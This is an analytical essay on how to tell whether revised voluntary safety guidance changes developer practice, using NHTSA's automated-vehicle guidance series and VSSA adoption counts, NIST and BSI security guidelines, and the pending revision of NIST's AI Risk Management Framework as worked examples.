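# Whether revised voluntary safety guidance changes what developers do

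## What voluntary safety guidance is and how a revision could work

Voluntary safety guidance is published advice on building or running a technology safely that nobody has a legal duty to follow. Government agencies write it, as do standards bodies, industry associations and individual companies, and they rewrite it as the technology changes, usually under a new number or date. Automated vehicles, computer security and artificial intelligence all depend on it heavily. A new version can look like progress on the day it appears. Whether developers then do anything differently is a separate matter, and nobody can settle it by reading the new text. ("Developer" covers any organisation that builds or operates the product in question, including one that merely runs a website with a login page.)

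Lawyers class such guidance as soft law, meaning rules or recommendations that set expectations but that no authority can directly enforce. *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019) gives a similar definition, which covers private standards, codes of conduct, best practices, statements of principle and certification programmes. The word "directly" matters because customers, insurers and courts can all make it expensive to ignore guidance that no regulator will enforce.

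Soft law on AI is common. *Soft law 2.0*, an article from a research programme at Arizona State University, counts 634 soft-law AI programmes up to the end of 2019, over 94% of them from 2015 or later. Governments started about a third. Many countries have little else. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that half of the twenty had no binding AI instrument of their own. Internationally, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies one treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, and treats the rest as soft law, including the commitments that AI companies made at the recent series of summits.

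The wording of a text is a poor guide to its legal status. Most of the 94 "must" requirements in the twenty-country mapping are not in hard law. Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues' *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses SHALL for strict conditions of conforming to the document, SHOULD for preferred courses of action and MAY for permitted ones. A private company that ignores a SHALL breaks no law, but it can no longer say that it conforms. The document has a firmer status for US federal agencies, because NIST writes minimum requirements for federal systems under statute.

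### The guidance in question

Most of the evidence comes from three bodies of guidance. For automated vehicles, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued a policy in 2016 and replaced it in September 2017 with *Automated Driving Systems*. *Automated Driving Systems* describes NHTSA's approach as "nonregulatory" and encourages each developer to publish a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA) describing how it approaches safety.

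In cybersecurity, NIST's guidelines cover passwords and other ways of logging in. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes IT-Grundschutz, or "basic IT protection", whose core is a compendium of modules. Each module sets out the threats and security requirements for one topic in about ten pages. BSI's *ISO 27001 certification on the basis of IT-Grundschutz* describes IT-Grundschutz as a de facto standard.

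Voluntary safety guidance for AI includes outside frameworks and public pledges, such as the eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned those commitments into a rubric for scoring 16 firms. AI companies also write their own policies, called frontier safety frameworks, on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models.

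Those self-written policies need separate treatment. When NIST raises a minimum password length, it is the issuer, the body that writes and revises the guidance. A bank controls its own login page, so one can check whether the page changed after the revision. When an AI company revises its own safety framework, it is both the issuer and the party bound. Adoption is then automatic, so it isn't evidence that the revision changed what the company does. The new text may also record a decision the company had already made, in which case the change in practice led to the change in policy. And a company about to miss a commitment can delete it and still comply with its own policy. A revised policy can only usefully be compared with the earlier version and with what the company actually did.

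In the Arizona State database, 18% of programmes, including Google's AI principles, were meant to influence only the organisation that wrote them, while the other 82% were also meant to influence outsiders. The White House pledges fall between the two groups because a government sought them but the companies chose to sign.

### What a revision can do to a text

A revision is a new version of guidance that adds to, tightens, loosens, reverses or only rewords the earlier one. Most do several of these at once. The 2025 NIST guideline, which replaced a 2017 text, has a change log with an example of each.

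| Kind of revision | Example from the 2025 NIST guideline | What one should see if developers respond |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | New requirements for login keys that software can copy between a user's devices | A safeguard or procedure appears where there was none |
| Tightening | A longer minimum for passwords that are the only login factor, now 15 characters | Settings below the new threshold rise; settings already above it stay put |
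| Loosening | A lower level of cryptographic testing for login devices at the highest assurance level | Some developers move to the cheaper option, though none has to |
| Reversing | An end to the ban on sending login codes to internet phone numbers; a new ban on approving a login by comparing codes on two devices | A formerly banned practice appears, or a formerly accepted one disappears |
| Rewording | "Memorized secrets" become "passwords" | Nothing |

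Revisions that tighten or reverse guidance are the easiest to test, because a product that satisfied the old version can visibly fail the new one. Loosening is harder to test because developers who change nothing still comply, so unchanged practice doesn't show whether they read the revision. Rewording can serve as a check on the method. If practice shifts after an issuer changes only the vocabulary, something other than the revision caused the shift.

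Compliance with a revised guideline is therefore a weak measure of its effect, because the revision may have moved closer to what people already did. *Improving adherence to colorectal cancer surveillance guidelines*, a trial of ways to improve follow-up screening for bowel cancer, found that 49% of respondents were in line with the new guidelines and only 29% with the old ones, although the old ones had stood for more than ten years. Some doctors may have heard of the changes early, but the researchers thought it more likely that the new recommendations were simply closer to what doctors had been doing for two decades.

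The effect of a revision also depends on what happens to the old version. A version is superseded once the issuer has replaced it, even if people still use it. NIST marks its superseded texts. The cover notice on a 2024 draft of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2024) gives a withdrawal date and states that the document remains available "solely for historical purposes". Germany's BSI is running two versions side by side. It released the catalogue for its new edition, Grundschutz++, on 1 January 2026, but the previous edition stays valid until the end of 2028, as Puppe reported in *BSI publishes first guide for IT Basic Protection++* (2026). Organisations can seek certification under the new edition only from 1 January 2027, according to Puppe's later article *Grundschutz++* (2026). Finding no change in German practice in mid-2026 would therefore be weak evidence that the revision had no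 effect.

### From publication to safety

For a revision to make anyone safer, the issuer has to publish it and developers have to notice it. Some developers must then adopt the new version on paper, meaning that they make, sign or publish a statement that they follow it. Some must then change their practice, meaning what their products, settings or procedures actually do. Finally, the changed practice has to improve a safety outcome, such as the number of crashes, breaches or cases of misuse.

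Losses compound along the way. Take an invented example. An issuer revises guidance for 1,000 firms, none of which yet does what the new version recommends. Of these, 80% notice the revision, which makes 800. Half of the 800 announce that they follow it, and half of those 400 really change their products. That leaves 200 firms:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20%.

A researcher who surveyed awareness would report 80%, one who counted public statements would report 40%, and one who tested products would report 20%, and all three would be correct. Suppose also that the change prevents one in ten incidents at each firm that makes it, and that incidents are spread evenly across the industry. Total incidents would then fall by 2%, which ordinary year-to-year variation could easily hide. If 15% of all firms would have made the change anyway, the revision accounts for only 5 of the 20 percentage points.

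Medical researchers have measured sequences of this kind. Widyahening, van der Graaf and colleagues (2014), in *Awareness, agreement, adoption and adherence to type 2 diabetes mellitus guidelines*, surveyed 399 Indonesian general practitioners about seven recommendations. Between 66% and 91% knew of each recommendation, and between 48% and 68% reported following it more than half the time. To count as adherent, doctors also had to name a system they had for promoting or monitoring its use, and between 2% and 45% met that test. The general pattern is informative, although part of the last drop comes from the strictness of the test, and all the figures rely on the doctors' own accounts, which may overstate how well they follow the guidelines.

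The share did not shrink at every step, though. Only 41% agreed with the advice to diagnose diabetes from a single random blood test in patients with classic symptoms, but more than 41% used it, apparently because it was practical. Developers can skip steps too. If a firm's software supplier changes a default setting, the firm may end up following a revision that nobody there has read.

Organisation theorists have also found the most trouble in the last two steps. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell distinguish two gaps. The first is between policy and practice, where an organisation does not do what its documents promise. The second is between means and ends, where it keeps its promises but the promised benefit does not follow. They argue that the second is now more common and more consequential. If they are right, even careful measurement of practice would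 not show whether the guidance had its intended benefit.

For AI, there is decent evidence about whether practitioners notice and adopt guidance, but rather thin evidence about how products behave as a result. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies and found that practitioners had become more aware of responsible-AI work and companies had adopted more guidelines and toolkits, but limited training and uneven organisational support still hindered daily use. Of those studies, 106 relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

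### Where voluntary text gets its force

When developers follow guidance that no one can enforce, it is often because someone else has made following it a condition of something they want.

Certification is the most formal route. To obtain an IT-Grundschutz certificate, an organisation prepares reference documents, a BSI-certified auditor reviews them and inspects the site, and the BSI decides based on the auditor's report. The certificate is legally voluntary, but Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that German buyers often expect it in procurement and outsourcing, and that TISAX, a comparable scheme for the car industry, is effectively mandatory for suppliers that handle sensitive information. The German government described the mechanism in an answer to parliament (Bundestag, 2023), saying that a BSI technical guideline becomes binding only when the body that needs it specifies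 it.

Insurers can make cover conditional on a risk-management programme, as Marchant notes some did for nanotechnology. Liability takes longer to have an effect. A court may treat a company's failure to meet a well-known voluntary standard as evidence of negligence, and the US Federal Trade Commission can act against a firm that publicly promises to follow a code and then does not. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague. A recommendation also carries more weight from an agency with legal authority over a product's safety than from a trade association. The 2017 vehicle guidance came with no compliance requirement, as the law firm Crowell & Moring observed in *DOT and NHTSA Release New "2.0" Guidance for Automated Vehicles*, but in it NHTSA reaffirmed its existing authority over safety defects in automated vehicles.

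Soft law can also become binding. German legislation now obliges federal bodies to meet minimum requirements that derive partly from the IT-Grundschutz compendium, as Euro Security's *BSI:NIS-2 implementation* describes. Issuers of guidance do not always want this. NHTSA urged US states not to write its 2017 guidance into their statutes, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance* welcomed. By July 2026 the US federal government was itself developing safety requirements for autonomous vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The prospect of regulation can influence companies before any rule exists. *Soft law 2.0* cites video-game publishers, who created their own age ratings to avoid government regulation.

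All this makes it harder to judge how much a revision changes what developers do. If a carmaker rewrites its supplier contracts in the same month that a standards body issues a new version of its standard, suppliers may change their practices because of the contracts without ever reading the standard.

### Ceremony or learning

Sceptics hold that much adoption is ceremonial. The idea goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which argued that organisations adopt approved formal structures to gain legitimacy and keep those structures separate from their actual work. *Voluntary Standards and Ceremonial Adoption* (2023), a study of the LEED certificate for green buildings, applies the term to participants who accept a standard in principle but change nothing, and so benefit from the association at a lower cost. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*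 (2025) argues that AI companies' pledges to label machine-made content carry the same danger, because without enforceable standards or independent oversight a pledge can signal safety and deliver little.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that when nobody yet knows the right rule, softer arrangements give people time to acquire expertise, test solutions and learn from one another, and that these benefits outweigh the weaker pressure to comply. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) adds that voluntary codes can shape an organisation's culture, but it also reports the complaint that they are tokenistic and recommends combining them with binding rules. Revision is central to the case for voluntary guidance because an issuer can correct a voluntary text far faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

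Neither view holds everywhere. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) provides the best evidence on when each applies. It found that Chinese firms holding the same kinds of international certificate chose how far to comply, depending on their own capabilities, what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected. It is therefore better to assess each revision separately. Ceremonial adoption should produce more statements of support without changing measured practice, whereas guidance that taught people something should change practice even among developers who never signed anything.

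## Working out what a revision asks developers to change

To test whether developers responded to a revision, researchers first need to know what changes it called for. They can find out by comparing the old and new texts clause by clause.

A clause here means one request to one kind of developer. It has an actor, an action, often a condition such as a deadline or threshold, and a verb that shows how strongly the issuer recommends the action. One sentence of guidance can hold several clauses. For example, an agency might ask carmakers to send it a signed letter four months before road tests. A revision could drop the signature, shorten the notice period or change the recipient, and each change would ask carmakers to do something different.

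After splitting both texts into clauses, the evaluator matches each old clause to the closest new one to find requests the issuer dropped, then matches each new clause to the closest old one to find requests it added. The evaluator labels each change as adding, tightening, loosening, reversing or rewording a request. Dropping a request counts as loosening, because developers may then either stop or continue the requested action.

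The evaluator also has to check whether the old text still stands. If the new text replaces it, developers are asked to do only what the new text requests. They are asked to start any actions that appear only in the new text, and they may stop any that appear only in the old one. If the old text stays in place, developers are asked to do everything in either text. The new text can then add requests, but it releases developers from an old one only if the issuer writes that into it. Effective dates also affect which requests apply, since an issuer may publish a request long before it takes effect.

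Finally, the evaluator imagines a developer that did everything in the old text and lists what that developer would now do differently. If nothing would change, the issuer has only reworded its guidance. The changes may differ between, say, a robotaxi company and a maker of ordinary cars, so the evaluator makes a separate list for each kind of developer.

### From the 2016 policy to ADS 2.0

US federal guidance on automated vehicles is a good worked example because its versions are numbered and the early texts are detailed. The first version, NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016), advised developers on 15 areas, from crash protection to ethics. It used the levels of automation defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the system also monitors the road, but the driver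 must take over on request. Levels 4 and 5 don't need a human to take over, though a Level 4 system works only under certain conditions.

NHTSA mainly asked developers for a "safety assessment letter" for each automated system. For each of the 15 areas, the developer was to state whether the system met the guidance, did not meet it, or fell outside it, and a named company official was to sign each answer. NHTSA expected the letter at least four months before a developer began road testing a new automated feature. The letter was voluntary, but the agency planned to require it through a later rule.

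NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, the September 2017 replacement, has 12 "safety elements" where the old text had 15 areas. It drops privacy, ethical considerations, and registration and certification. It also replaces the letter with the VSSA, the public self-assessment. The table lists the changes that matter most to developers and one clause that stayed the same.

| Subject | 2016 policy | ADS 2.0 (2017) | Kind of revision |
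|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on safety | Send a letter to NHTSA for each system | Publish a self-assessment | Loosening, plus an added request to publish |
| Timing | Four months before road testing | Preferably before testing, but no need to delay | Loosening |
| Answer for each topic | Meets, does not meet or not applicable; signed | Considered or not applicable; no signature | Loosening |
| Significant updates | Send a new letter | NHTSA presumes developers will wish to update the document | Loosening |
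| Level 2 systems | Send a letter; guard against driver complacency and misuse | Outside the guidance, which covers Levels 3 to 5 | Loosening |
| Near misses | Collect data on crashes the system avoided | No request | Loosening |
| Sharing data | Plan how to share crash data with other organisations | Be able to share crash data with government | Loosening |
| Testing | Combine simulation, test track and road, and document the mix | The same combination is one option | Loosening |
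| After a crash | Keep a vehicle with damaged sensors out of automated mode | Make the vehicle safe at once, for example by cutting power; have repair documents available | Adding and loosening |
| Cybersecurity | Report vulnerabilities to the industry's information-sharing centre | Report incidents, exploits and threats too; prepare an incident response plan | Adding |
| Signals to the driver | Five indicators, such as "malfunctioning" | The same five | Rewording |

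Most of the changes loosen the guidance. The least conspicuous may be the change in the answers a company can give. Under the 2016 policy, a company whose system fell short in some area would have had to tick "does not meet" and have an official sign beside it. Under ADS 2.0, the same company can truthfully say that it considered the subject, whatever it then decided. Anyone who reads a 2017-style self-assessment as a claim to meet the guidance is applying the 2016 standard.

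In 2016 NHTSA wrote that manufacturers "should" define and document the conditions in which a system can drive, such as road types, speeds and weather. In 2017 it encouraged them to do so. The action is the same and neither text was binding, so "rewording" seems the better label, with a note that the recommendation became gentler, though someone could reasonably call it loosening. The same choice needs to apply to every clause, because this shift runs through the whole document and could otherwise dominate the count.

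A hypothetical robotaxi company plans to start testing a Level 4 system on 1 September. Under the 2016 policy, it would send NHTSA a letter with 15 signed answers by 1 May. If it extended the service from daytime to night driving in November, it would send another letter, because NHTSA counted a change in the hours of operation as significant. Under ADS 2.0, it could publish one document on its website before or after testing began, or not at all. It would also need a plan for responding to cyber-attacks if it had none, but could stop collecting data on near misses.

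The revision added no guidance for carmakers that sold only Level 2 systems, and it removed much of what had applied to them. In 2016 NHTSA had warned that drivers using these systems might trust the automation too much, and suggested a system that monitors the driver and brings the car to a safe state if attention lapses. ADS 2.0 has no section on Level 2. If Level 2 makers changed their driver monitoring after September 2017, something other than the new text would therefore have to explain the change.

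NHTSA postponed the 2016 letter until it had completed a review under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which governs federal requests for information. In an endnote to ADS 2.0, NHTSA reported that it had obtained clearance for the 2016 request, but by then it was replacing that request with a new self-assessment, which had to go through its own review. A researcher who found few letters from 2016 and 2017 could not conclude that developers had ignored the policy, because they may hardly have had the chance to follow it.

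A summary of the changes would have helped with only part of this. The list published by Insurance Journal includes the focus on Levels 3 to 5, the removal of unnecessary design elements from the self-assessment and a clarification that developers need not wait to test or deploy. The list is accurate but incomplete. Calling the last change a clarification understates the loss of four months' notice, even if that notice was voluntary, and the list omits near misses and the signature. A changelog is useful for finding changes in a revision, but the clauses it leaves out may be the ones that would change developers' behaviour.

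### Higher numbers, same advice

The U.S. Department of Transportation published *Preparing for the Future of Transportation*, also called Automated Vehicles 3.0 or AV 3.0, in 2018. Despite its number, AV 3.0 "builds upon—but does not replace" the voluntary guidance in ADS 2.0, according to its executive summary. From then on, developers faced O ∪ N in the notation above, and the 12 elements remained in place.

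Much of what AV 3.0 added concerns the government's own conduct. The department set out six principles for its policies, committed to interpreting "driver" in its regulations to include automated systems, and stopped recognising ten official proving grounds for automated vehicles. AV 3.0 also widened the scope to lorries, buses and roads, and to all levels of automation from 1 to 5. It affirmed the 2017 approach to self-assessment and, like ADS 2.0, encouraged developers to make their assessments public. The Eno Center for Transportation's *DOT Releases Version 3.0 of Autonomous Vehicle Guidance* describes the department as strengthening its commitment to the process it had established in 2.0.

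AV 3.0 has a ten-page chapter on the private sector, and it extended a series that had mostly concerned cars to bus and freight operators. Advice to those groups belongs in the "adding" column, under their names. But a developer of self-driving cars that had followed ADS 2.0 in full could keep following all 12 elements and still be in line with the advice on disclosure.

The 2020 document, *Ensuring American Leadership in Automated Vehicle Technologies* or AV 4.0, moved further away from advising developers. In a notice that December, NHTSA (2020) listed ADS 2.0, AV 3.0 and AV 4.0 as the three primary guidance documents on automated driving, but named ADS 2.0 as the most prominent source of its recommendations to developers. The notice cited AV 4.0 for an account of the agency's research programme, which contains nothing for developers to comply with.

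That notice was an early step towards possible regulation, but it could easily be mistaken for a revision because it was a new federal document about the safety of automated driving. NHTSA asked for comments on a future safety framework, including whether to encourage each developer to write a "safety case", meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The agency had not yet asked developers to write one, so a researcher who dated that request to December 2020 would be looking for a response to something developers had only been invited to discuss.

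The same notice mentions AV TEST, an initiative NHTSA had recently launched. It included a planned public website where companies could share details of their road tests, such as dates, routes and numbers of vehicles. This was a new voluntary request to developers, more specific than much of ADS 2.0, but it arrived between numbered versions and outside the series. Version numbers therefore don't reliably show whether advice has changed, so the search for new requests has to cover everything the issuer publishes, including programme pages and notices.

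NHTSA's 2026 notice, *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, supports the view that the advice to developers did not change. It announces that the agency intends to issue comprehensive new guidance and describes ADS 2.0 as the last agency guidance. This isn't quite conclusive, because the department published AV 3.0 and NHTSA may have been counting only its own documents. The description also seems to conflict with NHTSA's 2018 press release, *U.S. Department of Transportation Releases 'Preparing for the Future of Transportation'*, which presented AV 3.0 as "new Federal guidance". The two descriptions can both be true, since a document can give new guidance for the transport system as a whole without changing the advice to car developers.

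### The series in late 2026

In April 2025, the department and NHTSA announced an automated-vehicle framework with three principles: safety, fewer regulatory barriers and commercial deployment. In a later notice reviewing the framework's first year, NHTSA asked for comment on interim guidance about exemptions for commercial deployment. That guidance matters to companies seeking exemptions from federal vehicle standards, but it does not change the 12 elements for other developers.

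NHTSA was still preparing the real successor in September 2026. According to Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm's summary of the department's new national strategy, NHTSA expects it to cover remote operations, over-the-air software updates, how vehicles interact with emergency responders, and safety management systems, which are company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks. Until NHTSA publishes it, the nine-year-old guidance remains the current advice to developers.

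Those four topics show why a revision should be compared with earlier versions as well as the previous one. In 2016, NHTSA asked for a new letter whenever an update materially changed a system's performance in any of the 15 areas, so a detailed request about software updates would look like an addition if compared only with ADS 2.0. If the new guidance includes a similar request, it will reverse the 2017 loosening, and developers that kept their 2016 procedures will have little to do.

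The other topics have precedents too. Both early texts recommended that a remote dispatcher be able to know a driverless vehicle's status at all times, and that vehicles be able to respond to police directing traffic. In AV 3.0, the department promised technical help to public transport agencies developing safety management systems for automated buses. Extending that idea to car developers would add to the guidance for them. Without the wording, nobody can yet tell whether the new text will tighten these older requests or repeat them under new headings.

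### A revision still to come at NIST

NIST published version 1.0 of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. The framework lists outcomes for an organisation to achieve under each of four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. One outcome is that the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. The framework sets few thresholds of the kind found in NIST's password guidelines, so two companies can both follow it and do rather different things.

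In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. That instruction did not itself change the text that developers follow. NIST describes the framework on its website as under revision, and until the revision appears there is no new text to compare with version 1.0. Unreliable websites have reported a version 1.1 or 2.0. Readers can check such reports on NIST's own page for the framework. A real new version would come with a document to download and a statement about the status of the old one.

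Which conduct the deletions could affect still depends on whether each reference is in an explanatory passage or in one of the outcomes, and this can be checked in advance. The references to diversity have the clearest link to conduct because version 1.0 has outcomes under "govern" on workforce diversity and on having a diverse team inform decisions about risk. If NIST deletes these outcomes, a company that had widened its review panels, or kept records of who sat on them, could stop doing so and still follow the framework.

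The effect of the climate instruction is less clear. Version 1.0 asks organisations to assess and document the environmental impact of training and managing AI models. Deleting only the phrase "climate change" could leave that request intact, but an editor who read the instruction more broadly might remove it, and companies could then stop making the assessment.

For misinformation, the evaluator also has to look at the framework's companion profile for generative AI, which NIST published in July 2024. The profile covers misleading content under the heading of information integrity. If NIST edits only the framework, developers of generative AI will still find advice on misinformation in the profile.

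The outcome on fairness and bias affects products more directly than the outcomes on staffing do, because a company that stopped testing for bias might release a system that treated some groups worse. The Action Plan did not name this outcome, and NIST could remove every reference to diversity without changing it. If the new version keeps the outcome, the revision may have little to do with how models behave, but if NIST removes it, researchers could measure whether companies test less for bias.

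All of these changes would loosen the guidance, so companies could visibly respond only by dropping something they now do. It would be hard to attribute that to NIST, because the same administration was pressing companies on the same subjects in other ways. Changes in company paperwork seem more likely than changes in AI systems.

NIST has also begun to use the term "super intelligence" in the titles of some documents. The term may reflect the agency's priorities, but those titles do not amend the framework. They would matter to this comparison only if NIST stated that one of the documents replaced or supplemented version 1.0, or if the new framework contained requests about superintelligent systems.

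### New titles and moved text

Mistaking a new title for a new request does the most damage when an evaluator uses the new document's release date to measure change. Suppose a researcher counts the self-assessments published before and after AV 3.0 was released in October 2018. Some developers published theirs after that date, and the researcher credits them to AV 3.0. Had there been none, the researcher might have reported that developers ignored the revision. Neither conclusion would be sound, because on this point AV 3.0 repeated a request NHTSA had been making since September 2017.

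Comparing only the headings of two versions can miss changes in what developers are asked to do. Both the 2016 policy and ADS 2.0 have a heading called "Post-crash behavior." Under it, NHTSA first asked how a company would return a damaged vehicle to service. A year later, it emphasized what the vehicle should do immediately after the crash.

An evaluator who overlooks text that has moved may wrongly report that the issuer dropped it. ADS 2.0 removes privacy and ethics from the list of elements, but in the first endnote NHTSA calls both important and refers readers to a page on its website. In another endnote, NHTSA keeps part of the privacy advice by stating that developers must handle recorded data in line with their privacy agreements with customers. To find out whether the rest survived, the evaluator needs a copy of the web page from September 2017, because web pages can change without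 a new version number.

A second example is the 2016 policy's list of 28 driving skills, such as merging at high speed and yielding to pedestrians, which was adapted from work by a research programme at the University of California, Berkeley. ADS 2.0, the 2017 revision, omits the list but refers readers to the Berkeley research, so developers can still find the skills there. In 2016 NHTSA also asked each company to document its reasons for treating any skill as inapplicable, and ADS 2.0 contains no such request. An evaluator who checked only what happened to the list would miss this change.

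A keyword search can't settle these cases. The word "registration" appears several times in ADS 2.0, but in passages addressed to state governments about licensing test operators and recording automated vehicles on title documents. The 2016 area on registration and certification asked manufacturers to send NHTSA a description of their automated systems and to explain the systems' capabilities inside the vehicle. ADS 2.0, issued in 2017, drops the first request and keeps some of the second in its advice on educating consumers.

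## Counting who adopts a version

Once an evaluator knows what a revision asks for, they can count the developers that say they follow it. This count measures only stated adoption. The evaluator has to choose a denominator, meaning all the developers that could have adopted the guidance. They must also decide whether a signature is enough or the developer has to publish something, whether it has to name the version it follows, and whether to drop companies that have closed or let their web pages lapse. Two careful evaluators can make these choices differently and get quite different adoption rates from the same records.

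The VSSA, the public self-assessment that NHTSA requested in ADS 2.0, is a good practice case because adopting it produces a document, and NHTSA keeps an index of those documents. For now, a VSSA also shows which version of the guidance a developer adopted. Only ADS 2.0 asked for one, so a company that publishes a VSSA is responding to the 2017 text even if it doesn't say so.

### From one document to 26

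Adoption began slowly, then picked up. NHTSA released ADS 2.0 in September 2017, and by about January 2018 only Waymo, Google's self-driving spin-off, had published a VSSA, according to *Companies’ Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments*, a press release from the Californian campaign group Consumer Watchdog. General Motors and Ford had also published theirs by September 2018, Laing (2018) reported in The Detroit News article *Few Carmakers Submit Self-Driving Car Safety Reports*. In June 2019, NHTSA official Williams (2019) listed 16 documents in *Perspective on Voluntary Safety Self-Assessments*, and NHTSA's *Supporting Statement* (2021) put the total at 26 by 28 December 2020.

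Several things could explain the jump after September 2018. NHTSA was pressing companies to publish safety reports, and Congress was considering bills that would have made them compulsory, so some companies may have wanted to look prepared. The count alone can't show how much each of these mattered.

In August 2026, NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* index again had 26 entries, although companies had joined and left throughout the more than five years between the two counts. Awan (2026) reported that the Swedish freight company Einride published a VSSA in March 2026. The index also names nine companies whose links NHTSA removed because they no longer worked. Of the 16 documents on Williams's list, ten are still on the index and five belong to companies with removed links. The remaining one, a joint document from Mercedes-Benz and Bosch on Level 4 and 5 systems, no longer appears in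 either group. BMW's VSSA is also missing from both, though NHTSA had posted it on its website, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *New Automated Vehicle Safety Self-Assessment from BMW Reveals AV Technology Progress*.

These gaps affect the most widely available total. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) reports that 35 companies have ever provided a VSSA and that documents from 26 of them are still public. The total of 35 equals the 26 entries plus the nine removed links, so it almost certainly leaves out BMW.

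The official dates are harder to reconcile. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice about renewing its request for VSSAs, reports 27 since 2017, sorted by year of release. It dates only two to 2018 and 2019, although Williams had named 16 by the middle of 2019. It also dates 16 to 2021 through 2024. Those and the 26 that existed at the end of 2020 would make 42, far more than the notice's total of 27.

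One possible explanation is that NHTSA dated some companies by their latest edition instead of their first. Another is that it left out companies that had stopped operating in the United States. The notice is evidence against the first explanation, since NHTSA wrote that it knew of two companies that had added an appendix but none that had updated its full VSSA. But Ford had updated its 2018 document in June 2021, as Automotive Fleet's *Ford Updates Safety Self-Assessment for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2021) reported. Archived copies of the index would be a better source for a year-by-year curve.

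### Deciding who has lapsed

NHTSA removes an entry when its link stops working, but a broken link is weak evidence that a company has stopped developing automated vehicles. Robomart, a delivery-vehicle company, is among the nine removed, yet in July 2026 NHTSA was reviewing the company's application for an exemption from a vehicle standard, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Uber and Lyft, also removed, are still in business but sold their self-driving units years ago.

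The index can also lead to an overcount, because its 26 entries do not represent 26 active developers with current safety documents. Apple is still listed, although it reportedly gave up its car project in 2024. Ike, a truck developer that Nuro bought, is listed separately from Nuro. Ford's 2021 update describes a system it was developing with Argo AI, which shut down the following year.

Whether to count companies that have closed depends on the purpose of the count. If the evaluator wants to know how many developers responded to ADS 2.0, a company that published a VSSA in 2019 and closed in 2022 should stay in the count. If the evaluator wants to know what the public can now learn about vehicles on the road, the evaluator should drop both closed companies and outdated documents. Dividing every VSSA ever published by the number of companies active today mixes these two purposes, and the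 resulting rate would tend to rise as the industry shrank, even if no company published anything.

### Finding a denominator

No official list of automated-vehicle developers exists. The usual substitute is the list of companies with permits to test on California's public roads, because California requires a permit and publishes the names.

| Date | VSSAs | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About January 2018 | 1 | 49 California permit holders | 2% |
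| September 2018 | 3 | 55 California permit holders | 5% |
| June 2019 | 16 | None given | – |
| December 2020 | 26 | 58 California permit holders | 45% |
| October 2024 | 27 | 59 developers from several lists | 46% |
| August 2026 | 26 | None given | – |

The rise from 2% to 45% in three years holds under any reasonable choice of denominator, but the exact figures are much less certain. Volkswagen held a California permit in 2018, but told Laing that it was concentrating its testing in Germany and would publish a VSSA when it tested and deployed in the United States. It is on the index today, and counting it as a refusal in 2018 would have been unfair. Consumer Watchdog notes that only 19 of the 49 permit holders had to file California's annual report on how often their technology failed during 2017. With those 19 as the denominator, the first rate in the table would be 5% instead of 2%.

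Some developers are missing from the California list. A company that tests only in Texas can publish a VSSA without ever holding a California permit, which adds to the numerator but not the denominator. Dividing 26 by 58 therefore only approximates the share of listed companies that published a VSSA. NHTSA's 2021 statement also describes the 58 inconsistently, as a cumulative total in one passage and as companies with active permits in another.

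For its 2025 notice, NHTSA used a better denominator. It combined the companies in its own index, those on the California list and those that had reported crashes under a federal order, then removed any no longer operating in the United States. Of the remaining 59 companies, 27 had published.

Even this method probably overstates adoption. The combined list included every company that had published a VSSA, but it included a company that had not published one only if that company held a California permit or had reported a crash. The list would therefore omit any non-adopter that tested only outside California and had reported no crashes.

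The 27 were also counted loosely. They include two companies that offered only a web page and four whose links were dead. Without them, 21 of the 59 had a structured, working document, a rate of 36%. This one notice can support any rate from 36% to 46%, depending on the counting rules, so those rules need to be published with the rate.

Corporate ownership also complicates the count. Hyundai told Laing in 2018 that it would not be releasing anything at that point, and it is not on the 2026 index, but its self-driving venture, Motional, is. Whether Hyundai has adopted the guidance depends on whether one counts brands or the groups that own them.

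### The regulator's own forecast

Federal agencies have to estimate how much work their requests for information will cause, even when answering is optional, so NHTSA recorded how many VSSAs it expected. Few issuers of voluntary guidance provide such a record.

In 2017 NHTSA assumed that 60 developers would each publish every year. By 2021 it had noticed that no company had published more than once in three years, so it spread the same 60 over three years and forecast 20 a year. It called 60 a high-end figure, since only 26 had published. The new forecast was also too high. NHTSA's table lists 12 documents released from 2022 to 2024, an average of four a year.

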